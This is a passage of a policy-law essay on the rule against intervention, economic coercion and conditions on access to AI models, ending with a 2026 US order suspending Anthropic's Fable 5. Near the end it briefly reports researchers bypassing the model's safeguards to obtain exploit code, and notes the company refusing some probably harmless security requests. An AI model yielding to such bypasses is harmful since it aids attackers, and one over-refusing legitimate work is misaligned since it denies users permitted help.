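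*The Principle of Non-intervention* (Jamnejad and Wood, 2009) considers three other possible excuses: authorisation by the Security Council, consent and countermeasures. Consent does not excuse A if A obtained it by threats. A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act by which a state tries to make another stop breaking the law. Suppose B funds rebels in A, and A responds by funding rebels in B, promising to stop when B does. A's funding takes control away from B and would normally be intervention, but B's earlier wrong might excuse it if A met the strict legal conditions for countermeasures.

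A state may also hide an improper aim behind a proper one. After Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, Turkey leaked evidence to the press and demanded that Saudi Arabia hold the killers to account. Saudi Arabia had no right to murder him, so that demand did not concern its reserved domain. But Helal thinks Turkey also wanted to weaken the crown prince and perhaps keep him from the throne, which did concern that domain. He still finds no breach, because leaks and official statements are not coercive means. If Turkey had used unlawful sanctions, investigators would have had to work out which aim the sanctions served.

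### Patterns of acts

Suppose that in January A's largest AI supplier, on its government's instructions, starts answering B's support requests more slowly. In March A's trade ministry opens an inquiry into B's steel exports. In May A offers cheap models to B's neighbour, and in June its ambassador remarks that B's vote on the treaty will be "noticed". A can explain each event separately, but B will say they make sense only together.

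The Commission's Article 15 covers composite breaches, in which a series of acts is unlawful as a whole. Helal argues that violations of the rule against intervention normally take this form, because states combine military, economic, cyber and political pressure in a single strategy. He criticises the Court for examining each American measure against Nicaragua separately. The Court found that support for the contras was unlawful intervention but that the trade embargo, the smaller sugar quota and the loss of aid were not. Helal would first test each act against the specific rule that governs it. He would then ask whether the whole campaign used unlawful means, alone or together with lawful ones, to force a choice within Nicaragua's reserved domain.

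He treats offers in the same way. Offering aid in return for a vote is ordinary diplomacy. But an offer is part of coercion if a state imposes unlawful sanctions and then offers to lift them, or withholds something it already owes and then offers to provide it. His example of the second is a United States that refuses to honour its defence treaties with Japan and South Korea unless they raise their military budgets.

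Helal's account would help B only if at least one of A's measures between January and June was unlawful. He would count a campaign of entirely lawful acts as persuasion, however carefully A had coordinated it. His reading of Article 15 is also open to doubt. The article concerns acts that are wrongful when taken together under a particular obligation, such as the prohibition of genocide, and states have never clearly said that the rule against intervention works this way.

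The parties to a pledge could settle both points by agreeing that a coordinated series of lawful acts may be a breach. They would need to say what connects the acts, since otherwise B could claim that any run of bad news was coordinated. The best evidence of a connection would be an internal order. Without one, B might show that A had attached the same demand to each measure, or that the pressure eased whenever B gave way. Under Article 15, a composite breach begins with the first act in the series, once there are enough acts to establish it. The slow support in January could therefore become part of a breach that nobody could have proved before June.

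### The measures against Qatar in 2017

Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and their partners provided a real test in June 2017, when they banned flights, expelled Qatari citizens and disrupted Qatar's trade. There was also a threat to dig a canal that would cut Qatar off from the mainland. The states then gave Qatar thirteen demands.

Most of the demands concerned Qatar's reserved domain, the matters it was legally free to decide for itself. Its neighbours told it to reduce its ties with Iran, close a Turkish military base and end military cooperation with Turkey. They also wanted it to shut down the broadcaster Al Jazeera and other media, and to bring its military, political, social and economic policies into line with theirs.

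Other demands may have fallen outside the domain. The coalition told Qatar to stop interfering in its neighbours' affairs, to stop supporting terrorist organisations, and to pay for deaths and financial losses allegedly caused by its policies. If Qatar had done these things, it may already have had a legal duty to stop and to pay compensation, and its neighbours could press it to do so. But Qatar disputed the accusations, and a state does not lose its freedom to choose merely because others accuse it of breaking the law.

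Even if the accusations were true, they would not excuse the whole campaign. Pressure is exempt from the rule only when it is strictly limited to enforcing existing obligations. The coalition used the same measures to support both its demands about terrorism and its demand to close a television station, so the terrorism demands could not justify the pressure to close the station.

Attribution and intent are easy to show, because the governments acted openly and obviously wanted Qatar to comply. The dispute is over what harm is enough to count as coercion. If coercion requires force, there was probably no coercion. If it requires unlawful harm, the answer depends on whether the flight bans, expulsions and trade restrictions broke treaties or violated people's rights. Under Helal's approach, if some measures were unlawful, the whole campaign could count as a single breach. If severe but lawful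 harm is enough, someone would have to measure how much the blockade harmed Qatar.

Qatar was rich enough to hold out until its neighbours gave up. That does not show the pressure was mild, since a poorer country might have closed Al Jazeera within a month.

### Whether the test is too vague to use

Lawyers have complained about the word "intervention" for at least a century. Townley (2019), in *Intervention's Idiosyncrasies*, finds two opposite criticisms of the rule against intervention. Some read it so strictly that it would forbid economic sanctions and other common tools of foreign policy. Others think it too vague to mean anything. The British government took the second view when states considered making intervention an international crime, saying the concept lacked "the necessary precision".

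Townley traces part of the confusion to the negotiations of the 1960s. Many states wanted the UN's ban on force to cover economic pressure. When they lost that argument, they turned to the rule against intervention, which they seem to have expected to be a similarly clear ban. Latin American states, which had long understood intervention in categorical terms, drafted much of the language.

The resulting texts differ in small ways that could change the outcome of a case. In 1965 the General Assembly condemned coercion that aimed to subordinate a state's sovereign rights or to secure advantages from it. In 1970 it replaced "or" with "and". Under the later wording, a state might not be in breach if it coerced another without seeking any advantage for itself. Some lawyers add that the advantage must be undue, and the United States argued similarly in defending its trade measures against Nicaragua.

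Townley thinks the prohibition on intervention works better as a standard than as a precise rule. He borrows a traditional example in which a rule tells drivers at a railway crossing to stop and look, while a standard tells them to take reasonable care. A standard can deal with situations its drafters did not foresee, but people often cannot tell whether someone has met it until after the event.

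One reply to the charge of vagueness is that most general rules are clear in some cases and doubtful in others. A ban on vehicles in a park clearly covers cars, even if it is unclear whether it covers electric scooters. Replacing "coercion" with a fixed list of forbidden acts would remove the doubt, but states would have to negotiate again whenever somebody invented a new way to coerce, which would be a serious defect in a pledge about AI. Helal also rejects the view that the rule is mere exhortation, but he tries to make it more exact by asking whether each instrument is lawful instead of guessing at its effect.

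Both replies work better for law than for a political promise. Helal's version relies on existing law to determine which instruments are forbidden, and there is still little law about AI. A general standard relies on someone to apply it. States that go to the International Court of Justice have a judge to do this, but unless A and B appoint one, A will decide for itself whether it took reasonable care. A and B therefore have more reason than the General Assembly had to argue over "and" and "or" before they sign.

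## Economic pressure

Suppose A tells B that it will stop buying B's steel unless B changes its vote on a treaty. If no trade agreement obliges A to buy the steel, A could lawfully stop without giving a reason. It is therefore not obvious why threatening to stop, which gives B a way to avoid the loss, is worse than simply stopping.

Blackmail raises the same puzzle in criminal law. Someone who has photographed a minister with her lover may be free to publish the picture, and anyone may ask a minister for money. But in most countries it is a crime to threaten to publish the picture unless she pays. One common explanation is that the blackmailer uses a freedom he has for one purpose as leverage over something else. A does much the same if it directs B's foreign policy by using its freedom to choose its suppliers.

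Governments routinely bargain with lawful threats. If state A threatens a tariff on state B's steel unless B lowers its own tariff on A's cars, few people would call that domination. A pledge that covered every lawful threat would prohibit this kind of ordinary trade bargaining.

The International Court of Justice has done little to separate the two. In *Nicaragua* it held that a state "is not bound to continue particular trade relations longer than it sees fit", unless a treaty or another specific obligation requires it. It also ruled that the American embargo was not intervention, saying in paragraph 245 that it was "unable to regard such action on the economic plane" as a breach. Hofer (2017), in *The Developed/Developing Divide on Unilateral Coercive Measures*, finds it unclear whether "such action" meant embargoes in general or only what the United States had done to Nicaragua.

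The embargo was still unlawful because it broke a 1956 treaty of friendship and commerce. Without that treaty, the embargo could have been lawful, and Nicaraguan exporters would have lost just as much. The treaty would matter a great deal to Helal, who judges coercion by whether the means are lawful. B may have no treaty covering the trade it depends on most, in which case only the pledge could limit how A uses that trade.

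### The dispute in the General Assembly

Every year the UN General Assembly passes resolutions condemning what it calls unilateral coercive measures. The term covers sanctions that states impose on their own initiative, including the EU's sanctions on outsiders, but not those the Security Council orders. Developing countries promote these resolutions, and Western governments generally oppose them.

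In 2015 Idriss Jazairy, the UN's special rapporteur on the subject, asked whether so many resolutions pointed to a new rule of customary law. Hofer concludes that they do not, because Western states keep imposing sanctions and calling them lawful. The resolutions' wording is also too vague to establish a rule. One urges states to stop taking unilateral measures "not in accordance with international law", which leaves open whether sanctions violate that law.

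Hofer thinks the deadlock has as much to do with how governments see themselves as with legal reasoning. States that impose sanctions usually present them as a way to enforce international law. Targeted states are more likely to see them as strong states imposing their will.

Neither side is entirely consistent. China and Russia condemned unilateral sanctions in a joint declaration in 2016. Four years later, China restricted imports from Australia, which had called for an international inquiry into the origins of Covid-19. The EU has moved in the opposite direction, and since 2023 its law has recognised that trade restrictions can amount to coercion that international law forbids. If a pledge simply banned "economic coercion", each government could sign it while thinking only of pressure from others.

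### The embargo on Cuba

The United States has kept a comprehensive trade embargo on Cuba for more than half a century, aiming to change Cuba's system of government. That aim plainly intrudes on Cuba's reserved domain, so only the means are in doubt.

It is hard to accept that lawful measures can never coerce, because a state could then spend decades impoverishing a foreign population to bring down its government without this counting as coercion. But if severe economic harm counts as coercion, the rule would also cover many sanctions that Western governments consider justified, except where the target was already breaking its obligations. The United States would presumably answer Cuba that it does not owe any country access to its market.

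That answer covers only America's own trade. The United States has also used secondary sanctions, which penalise foreign companies for doing business with Cuba or Iran. *The Anti-Coercion Instrument* (Peters and Abrahamsson, 2026), a master's thesis in trade law, describes the EU's response, the 1996 Blocking Statute, which forbids EU companies to obey the American laws listed in its annex and lets them recover damages. The statute seems to have had little practical effect, since a company that trades on both sides of the Atlantic must break either American or European law.

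A's freedom not to trade with B does not obviously include stopping a third country from trading with B. A pledge could set a firm rule that allows A to withdraw its own business but not to punish others for continuing theirs. Applying this rule would not require measuring anyone's losses, but it would give B little protection in markets where A is the only supplier.

### The EU's definition

The European Union's Anti-Coercion Instrument, formally *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), probably contains the most detailed definition of economic coercion now in force. Under Article 2, economic coercion exists when a country outside the EU applies or threatens a measure affecting trade or investment in order to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or abandon a particular act, and thereby interferes in its legitimate sovereign choices.

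Several of these terms are broader than they look. A "measure" can be an omission, so customs officers who leave import licences unprocessed may be applying one. A "particular act" can be even a statement of opinion by a public body. The conduct must be attributable to the other state, under the same International Law Commission rules that a pledge might use. The words "in order to" require a purpose, so a tariff that hurts Europe by accident is not coercion.

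A measure can meet the EU's definition of coercion whether or not it is lawful, but its lawfulness affects how the EU may respond. If the coercion violates international law, the EU may suspend obligations of its own, such as a tariff commitment. Otherwise, its response must comply with those obligations. Under the preamble, coercion becomes unlawful at "a certain qualitative or quantitative threshold", but no number is given.

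Article 2 requires the EU to consider five things. The first is how intense, frequent, long-lasting and broad the measure is, and the pressure it creates. The second is whether the other country has a pattern of such interference, including against countries outside the EU. The third is how far the measure intrudes on an area of sovereignty. The fourth is whether the other country is acting on an internationally recognised concern, and the fifth is whether it first made a serious attempt to settle the matter through negotiation or a court.

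These criteria separate the two steel threats fairly well. B's vote on a treaty is central to its sovereignty, while trading partners routinely negotiate car tariffs. But the criteria are factors to weigh, in no order of importance, and two honest officials could reach opposite results in a closer case. The criterion about earlier negotiations is the easiest for an outsider to check, since meetings leave records, but a state could easily satisfy it by holding meetings that nobody meant to succeed.

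The EU makes more allowance for good causes than the General Assembly did in 1970, when it ruled out intervention whatever the reason. The preamble to the EU's anti-coercion regulation lists peace and security, human rights, the environment and climate change as concerns that may explain a measure. If A restricted trade until B adopted AI safety tests, A could claim a similar concern, but would have to show that other countries recognised it.

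Leiden Law Blog's *The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument*, which examines the European Commission's 2021 proposal, concludes that the EU should want a high threshold for what counts as coercion. It points out that the EU grants some developing countries better trade terms if they adopt policies it favours on labour, human rights or the environment. Those countries have strongly criticised the withdrawal of such terms, and they could now accuse the EU of coercion under its own definition. A country that has built an export industry on these terms may lose as much from their withdrawal as from a new tariff, even if the EU could reply that it is only taking back a favour. An AI-leading state that withdrew cheap services from its friends would face the same question of whether this was coercion.

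The procedure matters as much as the definition. The Commission, the EU's executive, investigates suspected coercion. The Council, where member states' ministers vote, then decides whether it has taken place.

| Stage | Who acts | Vote | Normal time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examination | The Commission, which may decline to open one | None | 4 months |
| Finding of coercion | The Council | Qualified majority | 8 weeks, or 10 with a delay |
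| Talks with the other country | The Commission | None | A reasonable period |
| Countermeasures | The Commission, with a committee of member states | The committee must deliver an opinion | Up to 6 months to assess the need, then up to 3 months before they apply |

A qualified majority means at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. GMF's *The EU's Anti Coercion Instrument* notes that this is easier to reach than the unanimity required for the EU's ordinary sanctions. The countermeasures can include tariffs and limits on access to the EU market, and they must be proportionate and end when the coercion ends. A case that took the full time listed in the table for every step would last about fifteen months, though the Commission can skip the final warning in some circumstances.

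### Lithuania and Greenland

China's measures against Lithuania were one reason the EU created its Anti-Coercion Instrument. In 2021 Lithuania let Taiwan open a representative office under its own name, and had also publicly supported the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China. According to Peters and Abrahamsson, China responded by blocking Lithuanian goods and threatening European multinationals with sanctions. The EU took the dispute to the World Trade Organization (WTO), but a panel there could rule only on whether the trade measures broke WTO rules, not on whether China was using them to change Lithuania's foreign policy.

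The EU's definition did not yet exist, but it would have fitted the case well. China's measures affected trade, and China wanted to reverse Lithuania's own decisions and statements. China could have argued that Lithuania's choice was not entirely free because it had broken earlier undertakings about Taiwan. To argue this, China would at least have had to admit what the measures were for.

Severity is harder to judge. Neither country was close to being the other's main trading partner, so an official who counted only lost sales to China might have found the pressure modest. The threats to multinationals could do more damage. If a carmaker drops a Lithuanian parts supplier to protect its own sales in China, Lithuania loses business inside the EU, and the loss won't appear in Chinese customs records. The definition covers such pressure, but someone has to prove that Chinese officials made the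 threat, and the carmaker may not want to testify.

In January 2026, US President Trump announced extra tariffs on goods from eight European countries, to last until the "full purchase" of Greenland, a territory of Denmark, the Greek news site Real.gr reported. The Swedish magazine The Perspective (2026) puts the threatened rate at up to 25% and says Trump backed down at the World Economic Forum in Davos.

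Trump made the demand openly, on behalf of his government, and it concerned who owns a member state's territory. Peters and Abrahamsson record that American officials were worried about Russian and Chinese influence in the region, and security is one of the concerns the EU recognises. But Denmark could have addressed that worry without selling the island. The preamble requires a threat to be credible, so an official who wanted to avoid a finding could still have questioned whether one withdrawn so soon was credible, though that objection would have been weak while the threat stood.

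French President Emmanuel Macron wanted the EU to activate its anti-coercion instrument against the United States, according to Antena 3's *Macron vrea "activarea instrumentului anti-coerciție" al UE împotriva SUA*. The European Parliament asked for the same. The Commission held back while it negotiated, and Trump softened his position. As of November 2026, the EU had never used the instrument, according to a Politico report relayed by the Macedonian news site Denar.

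### Why the EU has not used it

Peters and Abrahamsson attribute the lack of use to the complexity of defining economic coercion. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the Greenland case fit the definition and the EU still made no finding of coercion. Zurstrassen and Schaupp (2026) argue in *Europe needs new trade tools* that the obstacle is political, because Europe already has the tool it needs but lacks agreement to use it.

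*Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, a Global Trade Policy Observatory paper by Lukas Schaupp, explains the politics in more detail. The observatory compiled 27 publicly documented episodes of economic coercion against EU members since 2016. The states directly targeted or particularly exposed never came close to a qualified majority. The broadest episode involved only seven, and 12 member states do not appear in the data. A finding of coercion does not itself penalize the other country, but governments that fear retaliation have a reason to vote against it before anyone proposes a countermeasure.

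These figures show that a victim would always have needed the votes of governments with little direct stake. A majority may still have been possible, because states sometimes support a neighbour's cause at their own expense. The instrument may also have worked without anyone using it. The EU wrote it partly as a deterrent, and Trump may have backed down partly because he expected a response, though nobody can tell from the outcome alone.

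Schaupp proposes that published indicators should oblige the Commission to open an examination, and that the Commission, not the Council, should make the finding. Member states would keep control over countermeasures. France and Germany want a separate tool that the Commission could use unless a qualified majority of member states blocked it. UDN reported that the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said around the start of December 2026 that details of a new tool for restricting access to the single market would follow within a week. Wolf (2026), in *EU Anti-Coercion Trade Governance*, finds that the EU still lacks clear guidelines for applying countermeasures.

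The voting problem would be harder for a pledge by an AI-leading state, because most of the countries that had to declare that A had broken its promise to B would probably buy from A too. Schaupp's idea of separating the finding from the punishment could help, because a government may be more willing to let an independent body establish the facts if it has not yet committed to acting on them.

### Counting cases of coercion

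The number of cases researchers find depends on what they count. GTPO counted only publicly documented episodes aimed at EU members, and found 27. *Global weaponised trade and economic coercion case studies database* (Toohey and Wagner, 2025) covers the whole world from 2008 to 2024 and includes cases in which someone with a stake alleges coercion, whether or not the measure was lawful or legitimate. It could therefore list American sanctions that Washington regards as law enforcement alongside a Chinese import ban, if someone with a stake alleged coercion in each case.

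Both rules depend on publicity. A government that gives in quietly has little reason to complain afterwards, so the data probably overrepresent cases in which the target resisted. Allegations can also be false. Neither collection can therefore measure how much coercion takes place. One power might have more entries than another only because its victims feel freer to speak.

Economic pressure is more visible in some cases than in others. Trump announced his Greenland tariffs and stated the condition for avoiding them. Indonesia was much less open in 2019, during a dispute with the EU over palm oil. According to the European Commission, Indonesia "silently" held back imports of European wine, spirits and dairy products, and its officials refused licences or granted them only for products from elsewhere. Leiden Law Blog questions whether this was serious enough to count as coercion, since the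 goods made up a small part of EU exports. *Measured response*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, describes Chinese action against European companies in March 2021 as "de facto" sanctions. In such cases, a victim must first show that there was a policy.

China's export licences for rare earths are even harder to classify. Manufacturers need these metals for electric cars, wind turbines and fighter jets, and China dominates their supply. It introduced the licences in early 2025 without a quota or an embargo, but shipments fell sharply while officials processed the applications, which immediately affected carmakers with small stocks. Exports then recovered and ended the year higher than in 2024, so the annual figures don't show the disruption.

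The Business Times' *The rare-earth game*, an opinion article, argues that China has little reason to cut off rare-earth supplies completely. When China sharply reduced exports in 2010, prices surged, but buyers redesigned their products and found other sources. The ability to interrupt supply is worth more if China never fully uses it. Holding back also discourages rivals from opening new mines, which are profitable only if China stops selling. Under the coercion reading of a pledge, China would break its promise only if it attached a demand to the export licences or used them to take away another state's control. Under the capacity reading, the buyers' dependence would already be a problem.

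### What AI could add

The evidence so far comes from tariffs, customs offices and export licences, so any claim about how a lead in AI would change economic pressure is conjecture. Some of the changes, though, would build on methods governments already use.

AI might help a state target economic pressure more precisely. Carlo Altomonte, an economist at Bocconi University, explained at a panel summarised in IEP Bocconi's *Trade and Economic Coercion* (2026) that he can see what a company imports and from which country, but often not which firm supplied it. This makes it hard to identify a supplier on which a whole industry depends. An AI system might fill some of that gap by combining shipping records, company accounts and technical manuals. If the leading state, A, learned that every water utility in another state, B, relied on one of A's factories for a particular valve, A could threaten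 B by delaying a few crates. The delay would have severe effects even though the valves were worth little, so a pledge that defined severity by the value of lost trade would not cover it.

A could also target politicians more precisely. After Trump imposed tariffs on steel and aluminium in 2018, the EU targeted Kentucky bourbon and Harley-Davidson motorcycles. At the same panel, the former EU trade commissioner Cecilia Malmström said the EU chose these products because they sent a political signal in the United States at little cost to European consumers. With better models of B's economy and electorate, A might identify the few factories whose closure would make B's governing party lose its majority. It could spread the damage over many small measures, each with a plausible commercial reason. The EU's criterion about patterns of interference is meant to cover such campaigns, but investigators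 would still have to connect the measures.

The largest change might involve no threat. Suppose that A's companies use AI to make medicines at a quarter of the usual cost, and B's manufacturers close. A wanted nothing from B, so there has been no coercion under the EU's definition. Ten years later, B has no other source of insulin, and its ministers hesitate to vote against A. By the time A makes a demand that would break a pledge against coercion, B may no longer be able to refuse.

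B would do better to act before then. Zurstrassen and Schaupp describe an instrument the Commission is preparing, which would encourage alternative suppliers of critical goods. They suggest tying it to objective criteria, such as import concentration and the resulting security risks. A and B could similarly agree that A must help B find a second supplier once A's share of B's imports of a critical good passes a set level. B could also use AI to look for its own weak points, but if its best models came from A, it might have to reveal those weak points to A.

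## Conditions on access to AI models, chips and cloud services

With AI, A may put pressure on B by offering something B lacks, such as a powerful model, a shipment of chips or room in a data centre, on certain terms, whereas a tariff takes away part of a market B already has. Such conditional access is the hardest conduct to classify under a pledge, because every supplier sets terms. Suppose A offers B a model that reads cancer scans, provided that A's inspectors may check how B's hospitals use it. B's patients would get earlier diagnoses, but A would gain a say in how B runs its hospitals.

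A pledge not to dominate other states can't simply ban all conditions on access. A leader that had to supply everyone without terms, including people who wanted help with a pathogen, would probably supply nobody. But if the pledge allowed every condition, the leader could gradually gain control of another state's foreign policy by attaching demands to each licence.

### Threats, offers and baselines

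Philosophers have argued about such proposals since 1969, when Robert Nozick published an essay on coercion. A threat is a proposal to make people worse off if they refuse, and an offer is a proposal to make them better off if they accept. Many theorists have assumed that only threats coerce. But whether people would be worse off depends on the situation used for comparison, which Nozick called the baseline. Robbery is an easy case because the victim would have kept her purse if there had been no robber. Most later accounts also start from the target's situation before the proposal, according to *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*.

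E-International Relations' *Can Offers Ever Restrict Freedom?* distinguishes a predicted baseline, which is what would normally have happened without the proposal, from a moral baseline, which is what ought to have happened. The two differ when the proposer was already behaving badly. Suppose A has unlawfully blockaded B's main port for ten years and now proposes to leave if B changes its vote. This is an offer under the predicted baseline, since the ships would otherwise have stayed, but a threat under the moral baseline, since A had no right to be there.

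Harry Frankfurt objected to using the normal course of events as a baseline at all. *Coercion* (2026), a handout for a university ethics course, gives his example of a merchant who raises his prices. The customers are worse off than before, but the merchant is only making them a poorer offer. Frankfurt preferred a "subtraction baseline", which is roughly how the customers would fare without the merchant's contribution.

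For a pledge, a reasonable working test is that a condition is a threat if refusing it leaves the recipient worse off than it was entitled to expect, and an offer otherwise. The table compares this test with the other two. In each row, A demands that B expel a rival's telecoms firm or go without A's models.

| When A makes the demand | Compared with what B would normally expect | Compared with what B is entitled to | Compared with what B would have without A |
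|---|---|---|---|
| Before any supply | Offer | Offer | Offer |
| After B has come to depend on the models | Threat | Disputed | Disputed |
| After A promised to share them, but before delivery | Threat, if B believed the promise | Threat | Offer |

Before A supplies anything, B runs its tax office on its own software, and it will keep doing so if it refuses A's terms. B may regret refusing if its neighbours accept and grow richer, but A has taken nothing from it.

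Five years later, B has retired the old software, along with the clerks who understood it. A has renewed the licences every year without mentioning telecoms, and now it adds the clause. Measured against the renewal B expected, A's demand is a threat. A can reply that every contract ran for twelve months and that it never promised a sixth. B can answer that A urged it to scrap the old system and is therefore partly responsible for what happens when the new one stops. Frankfurt's baseline doesn't settle whether A is making a threat, because the result depends on how much of A's contribution one subtracts. Without this year's renewal, B has no working tax office, so A's new terms are still an offer, though a poorer one than before. But if one subtracts all five years, the terms are a threat, because B would still have its clerks and would be better off than A's refusal will leave it.

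In the last row, A has publicly promised to supply the model to every country at cost. B has never used it, so B loses no existing service by refusing the telecoms clause. But B was entitled to the model, and A is now demanding a concession for something it already owed. Helal treats a state that withholds what it owes, and then offers to provide it, in much the same way. A leader that promises to share its AI can therefore break its word by imposing a condition that would be harmless coming from a leader that had promised nothing, so a cautious government may promise very little.

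The philosopher Alan Wertheimer accepted that several baselines are useful and that the choice depends on what is at issue, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*. If A and B chose a baseline after a quarrel had begun, each would pick the one that suited it, so they would do better to fix one in the pledge. They might agree, for example, that once B has used a service for two years, it is entitled to the previous year's terms until it has had time to find another supplier. They would also have to depart from Nozick, who counted a threat as coercion only if the target gave in. Under his definition, B would have no complaint if it resisted.

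### Security, safety, commercial and political conditions

The baseline shows whether B loses anything by refusing. Whether A was wrong to ask also depends on what it asked for.

Security conditions limit where A's technology can end up. A might sell B chips on condition that B does not pass them to A's rival. The case for this is strong, since one careless customer could cause A to lose its lead or put a dangerous system in hostile hands. The United States sets such terms through export controls. Christakis explains in *The Anthropic episode* that the rules cover exports, re-exports and some transfers within a country, and that they treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Controls on remote access to chips go further, since they can affect customers who rent computing power without importing any chips.

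B may object that A is extending its foreign policy into B's economy, and that A alone decides who counts as a rival. The objection is stronger when the strictness of A's rules doesn't match the danger. Christakis cites a former US official who in June 2026 called it "absurd" that American policy allowed exports of advanced AI chips to China but stopped Canadians in the United States from using a leading AI model.

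A safety condition might require B to test a model before deploying it, or let the supplier watch for misuse. A pathogen designed in B could kill people in A, so A has an interest in such terms. But they can also expose B's secrets. The American AI company Anthropic keeps customer data from its Fable 5 model for 30 days to study attempts to get round the safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). This is a sensible precaution, but if B's foreign ministry drafted its cables with such a model, a company under another government's jurisdiction would hold a month of its drafts.

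Strict safeguards also block some legitimate work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company blocks some cybersecurity requests that are probably harmless, to be surer of stopping the harmful ones. An engineer in B looking for flaws in her own country's grid software could be refused. B could reasonably ask for an independent body to do the testing and for a way to appeal.

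Price is usually the least suspicious condition. Developers have to recover their costs, and a price rise looks like Frankfurt's merchant making a poorer offer. But a country may have become dependent at a price that was never going to last. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) notes that access to the best AI has so far been heavily subsidised, which is likely to change when OpenAI and Anthropic sell shares to the public. B would then face the higher price after dismissing its clerks. To show that A had coerced it, B would need evidence that A's officials had set the price to get something from B, such as proof that a neighbour that voted with A was paying half as much for the same service.

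Political conditions concern B's votes, its alliances or whose equipment it buys. Before B depends on A, A can fairly defend them by saying that governments have always rewarded their friends and that it has no duty to give its best tools to a state that is helping its enemy. But the demands fall within B's reserved domain and often have nothing to do with the technology. If A makes them once B depends on the supply, it is using its models just as it used its steel market in the earlier example.

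The American campaign to keep Huawei out of other countries' 5G networks, which Washington justified by presenting the company as a security risk, shows how security and political conditions can overlap. Suppose A will host its most advanced model in B only if B excludes telecoms equipment from a rival state. If B plans to keep the model in a data centre that runs on that equipment, A is protecting what it supplies. But if A also wants the rival's mobile masts removed from villages that the model's data will never pass through, that further demand is about which states B aligns itself with.

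A pledge could allow a condition only if it protects the technology that A supplies or prevents its misuse. A would probably try to stretch this test, since officials can connect almost anything to security. They would at least have to state the connection, and B could ask whether A applied the same rule to its allies.

China also sets terms on access, through its rare-earth export licences. When these slowed shipments in 2025, they left foreign buyers worse off than under the predicted baseline. That alone did not make the licences a threat, because a threat also needs a demand.

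### Conditions for the recipient's own good

Donors often say that their conditions will help the country that has to meet them. An AI-leading state might supply its models only if the recipient passes a privacy law or stops using AI to watch journalists. Wu (2023), in *Challenging Paternalistic Interference*, calls this "paternalistic interference", meaning intervention that claims a benevolent purpose and does not use or threaten force.

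Conditions on aid, trade and loans are common. The EU has put a human rights clause in all its development and trade agreements since 1992, as Wu notes. In February 2023, a few months after the worst floods in Pakistan's history, the International Monetary Fund offered the country a bailout on condition that it raise taxes on natural gas and cut electricity subsidies. The prime minister called the terms "beyond imagination" but said Pakistan would have to accept them.

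Wu challenges the common view that help of this kind couldn't be unlawful. She imagines China demanding that the United States legalise abortion and ban guns nationwide, and threatening sanctions on the people behind the existing policies if it refuses. China could say it was protecting pregnant women and schoolchildren, but few Americans would accept that as a reason to let Beijing rewrite their laws. The comparison is imperfect because China threatens a penalty in her example, whereas the IMF was offering a loan, but it does show that a kind purpose doesn't make a demand harmless.

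Wu argues that paternalistic interference often hides selfish motives, that it reflects the arrogance of Western governments and institutions, and that it takes away a political community's autonomy. All three objections could apply to AI. Suppose A insists that B's schools use A's content filter, to protect B's children. The filter may also send A's companies a lot of data about those children. Engineers who don't speak B's language would decide what counts as an insult in it. Even if the filter worked perfectly, B's parliament would not have chosen it.

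Wu proposes treating the reserved domain as a set of fundamental rights and defining coercion broadly enough to account for unequal power. This could help B after it had become dependent. But it would also make an offer to a weak state look suspicious because the state was weak. B's health minister may want the cancer model far more than she minds the inspectors, and A may prefer to give the model to nobody if it cannot send inspectors. Wu claims only that the law should sometimes prohibit paternalistic interference, and she offers only a working definition of it. States drafting a pledge would still have to specify which conditions they meant.

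The dilemma is larger if A offers its medicines, models and chips to every country that joins a coalition under its leadership. A democracy that feared an AI-armed dictatorship might defend this as the best way to spread the benefits of AI, because members would get richer and have a reason to keep chips away from the dictatorship. Under the working test, this is an offer because no country would have to join, and any that stayed out would keep what it had.

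But the offer becomes harder to refuse as the benefits of joining grow. If the coalition's medicines halved deaths from cancer, B's ministers would struggle to justify to voters staying out to keep a telecoms contract. And once B had joined and reorganised its hospitals around the coalition's models, A could back its next demand with a threat to withdraw them. A could limit the problem by supplying medicines without political terms and attaching conditions only to technology that a rival could turn into weapons. Fewer states would join, but those that did would be less likely to have done so out of desperation.

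### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly a leading state can withdraw an AI model. Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a small group of trusted organisations that defend computer systems.

Three days later the government ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using either version, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it disabled both versions for everyone but kept its other models running. According to Anthropic, the order gave no details of the security concern. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

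The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. People still disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic tested weaker models and found they could do the same. The company had a commercial reason to play down the flaw, but Christakis cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved later considered the document behind the alarm misleading. He also cites a Politico report that senior officials had thought the flaw dangerous enough to want the model taken down.

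Allies got no special treatment. According to The Next Web (2026), the British government asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", and European institutions lost access without notice. The European Commission responded that such controls "should not be discriminatory", as Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*.

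Many Europeans concluded that Washington had used a "kill switch", a way to shut off a digital service remotely. The French AI and Digital Council took this view three days after the order, describing the measure as deliberately aimed at people outside the United States and as part of a strategy to contain China. It also pointed to earlier cases. In 2019 Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela after an American executive order, and a French judge at the International Criminal Court has lost access to American digital services since the United States sanctioned him in 2025.

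Christakis rejects that reading of the June order. He argues that it singled out foreigners because of the law officials used, and Americans lost the models too. The government had reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model for everyone, including Americans. When the company did not, officials needed a legal power they could use immediately, and he doubts they had one that covered Americans using an American product at home. Emergency economic powers require a threat that comes largely from abroad, and the Defense Production Act is better suited to directing production than to recalling a product. Export controls were available, but they apply to foreigners.

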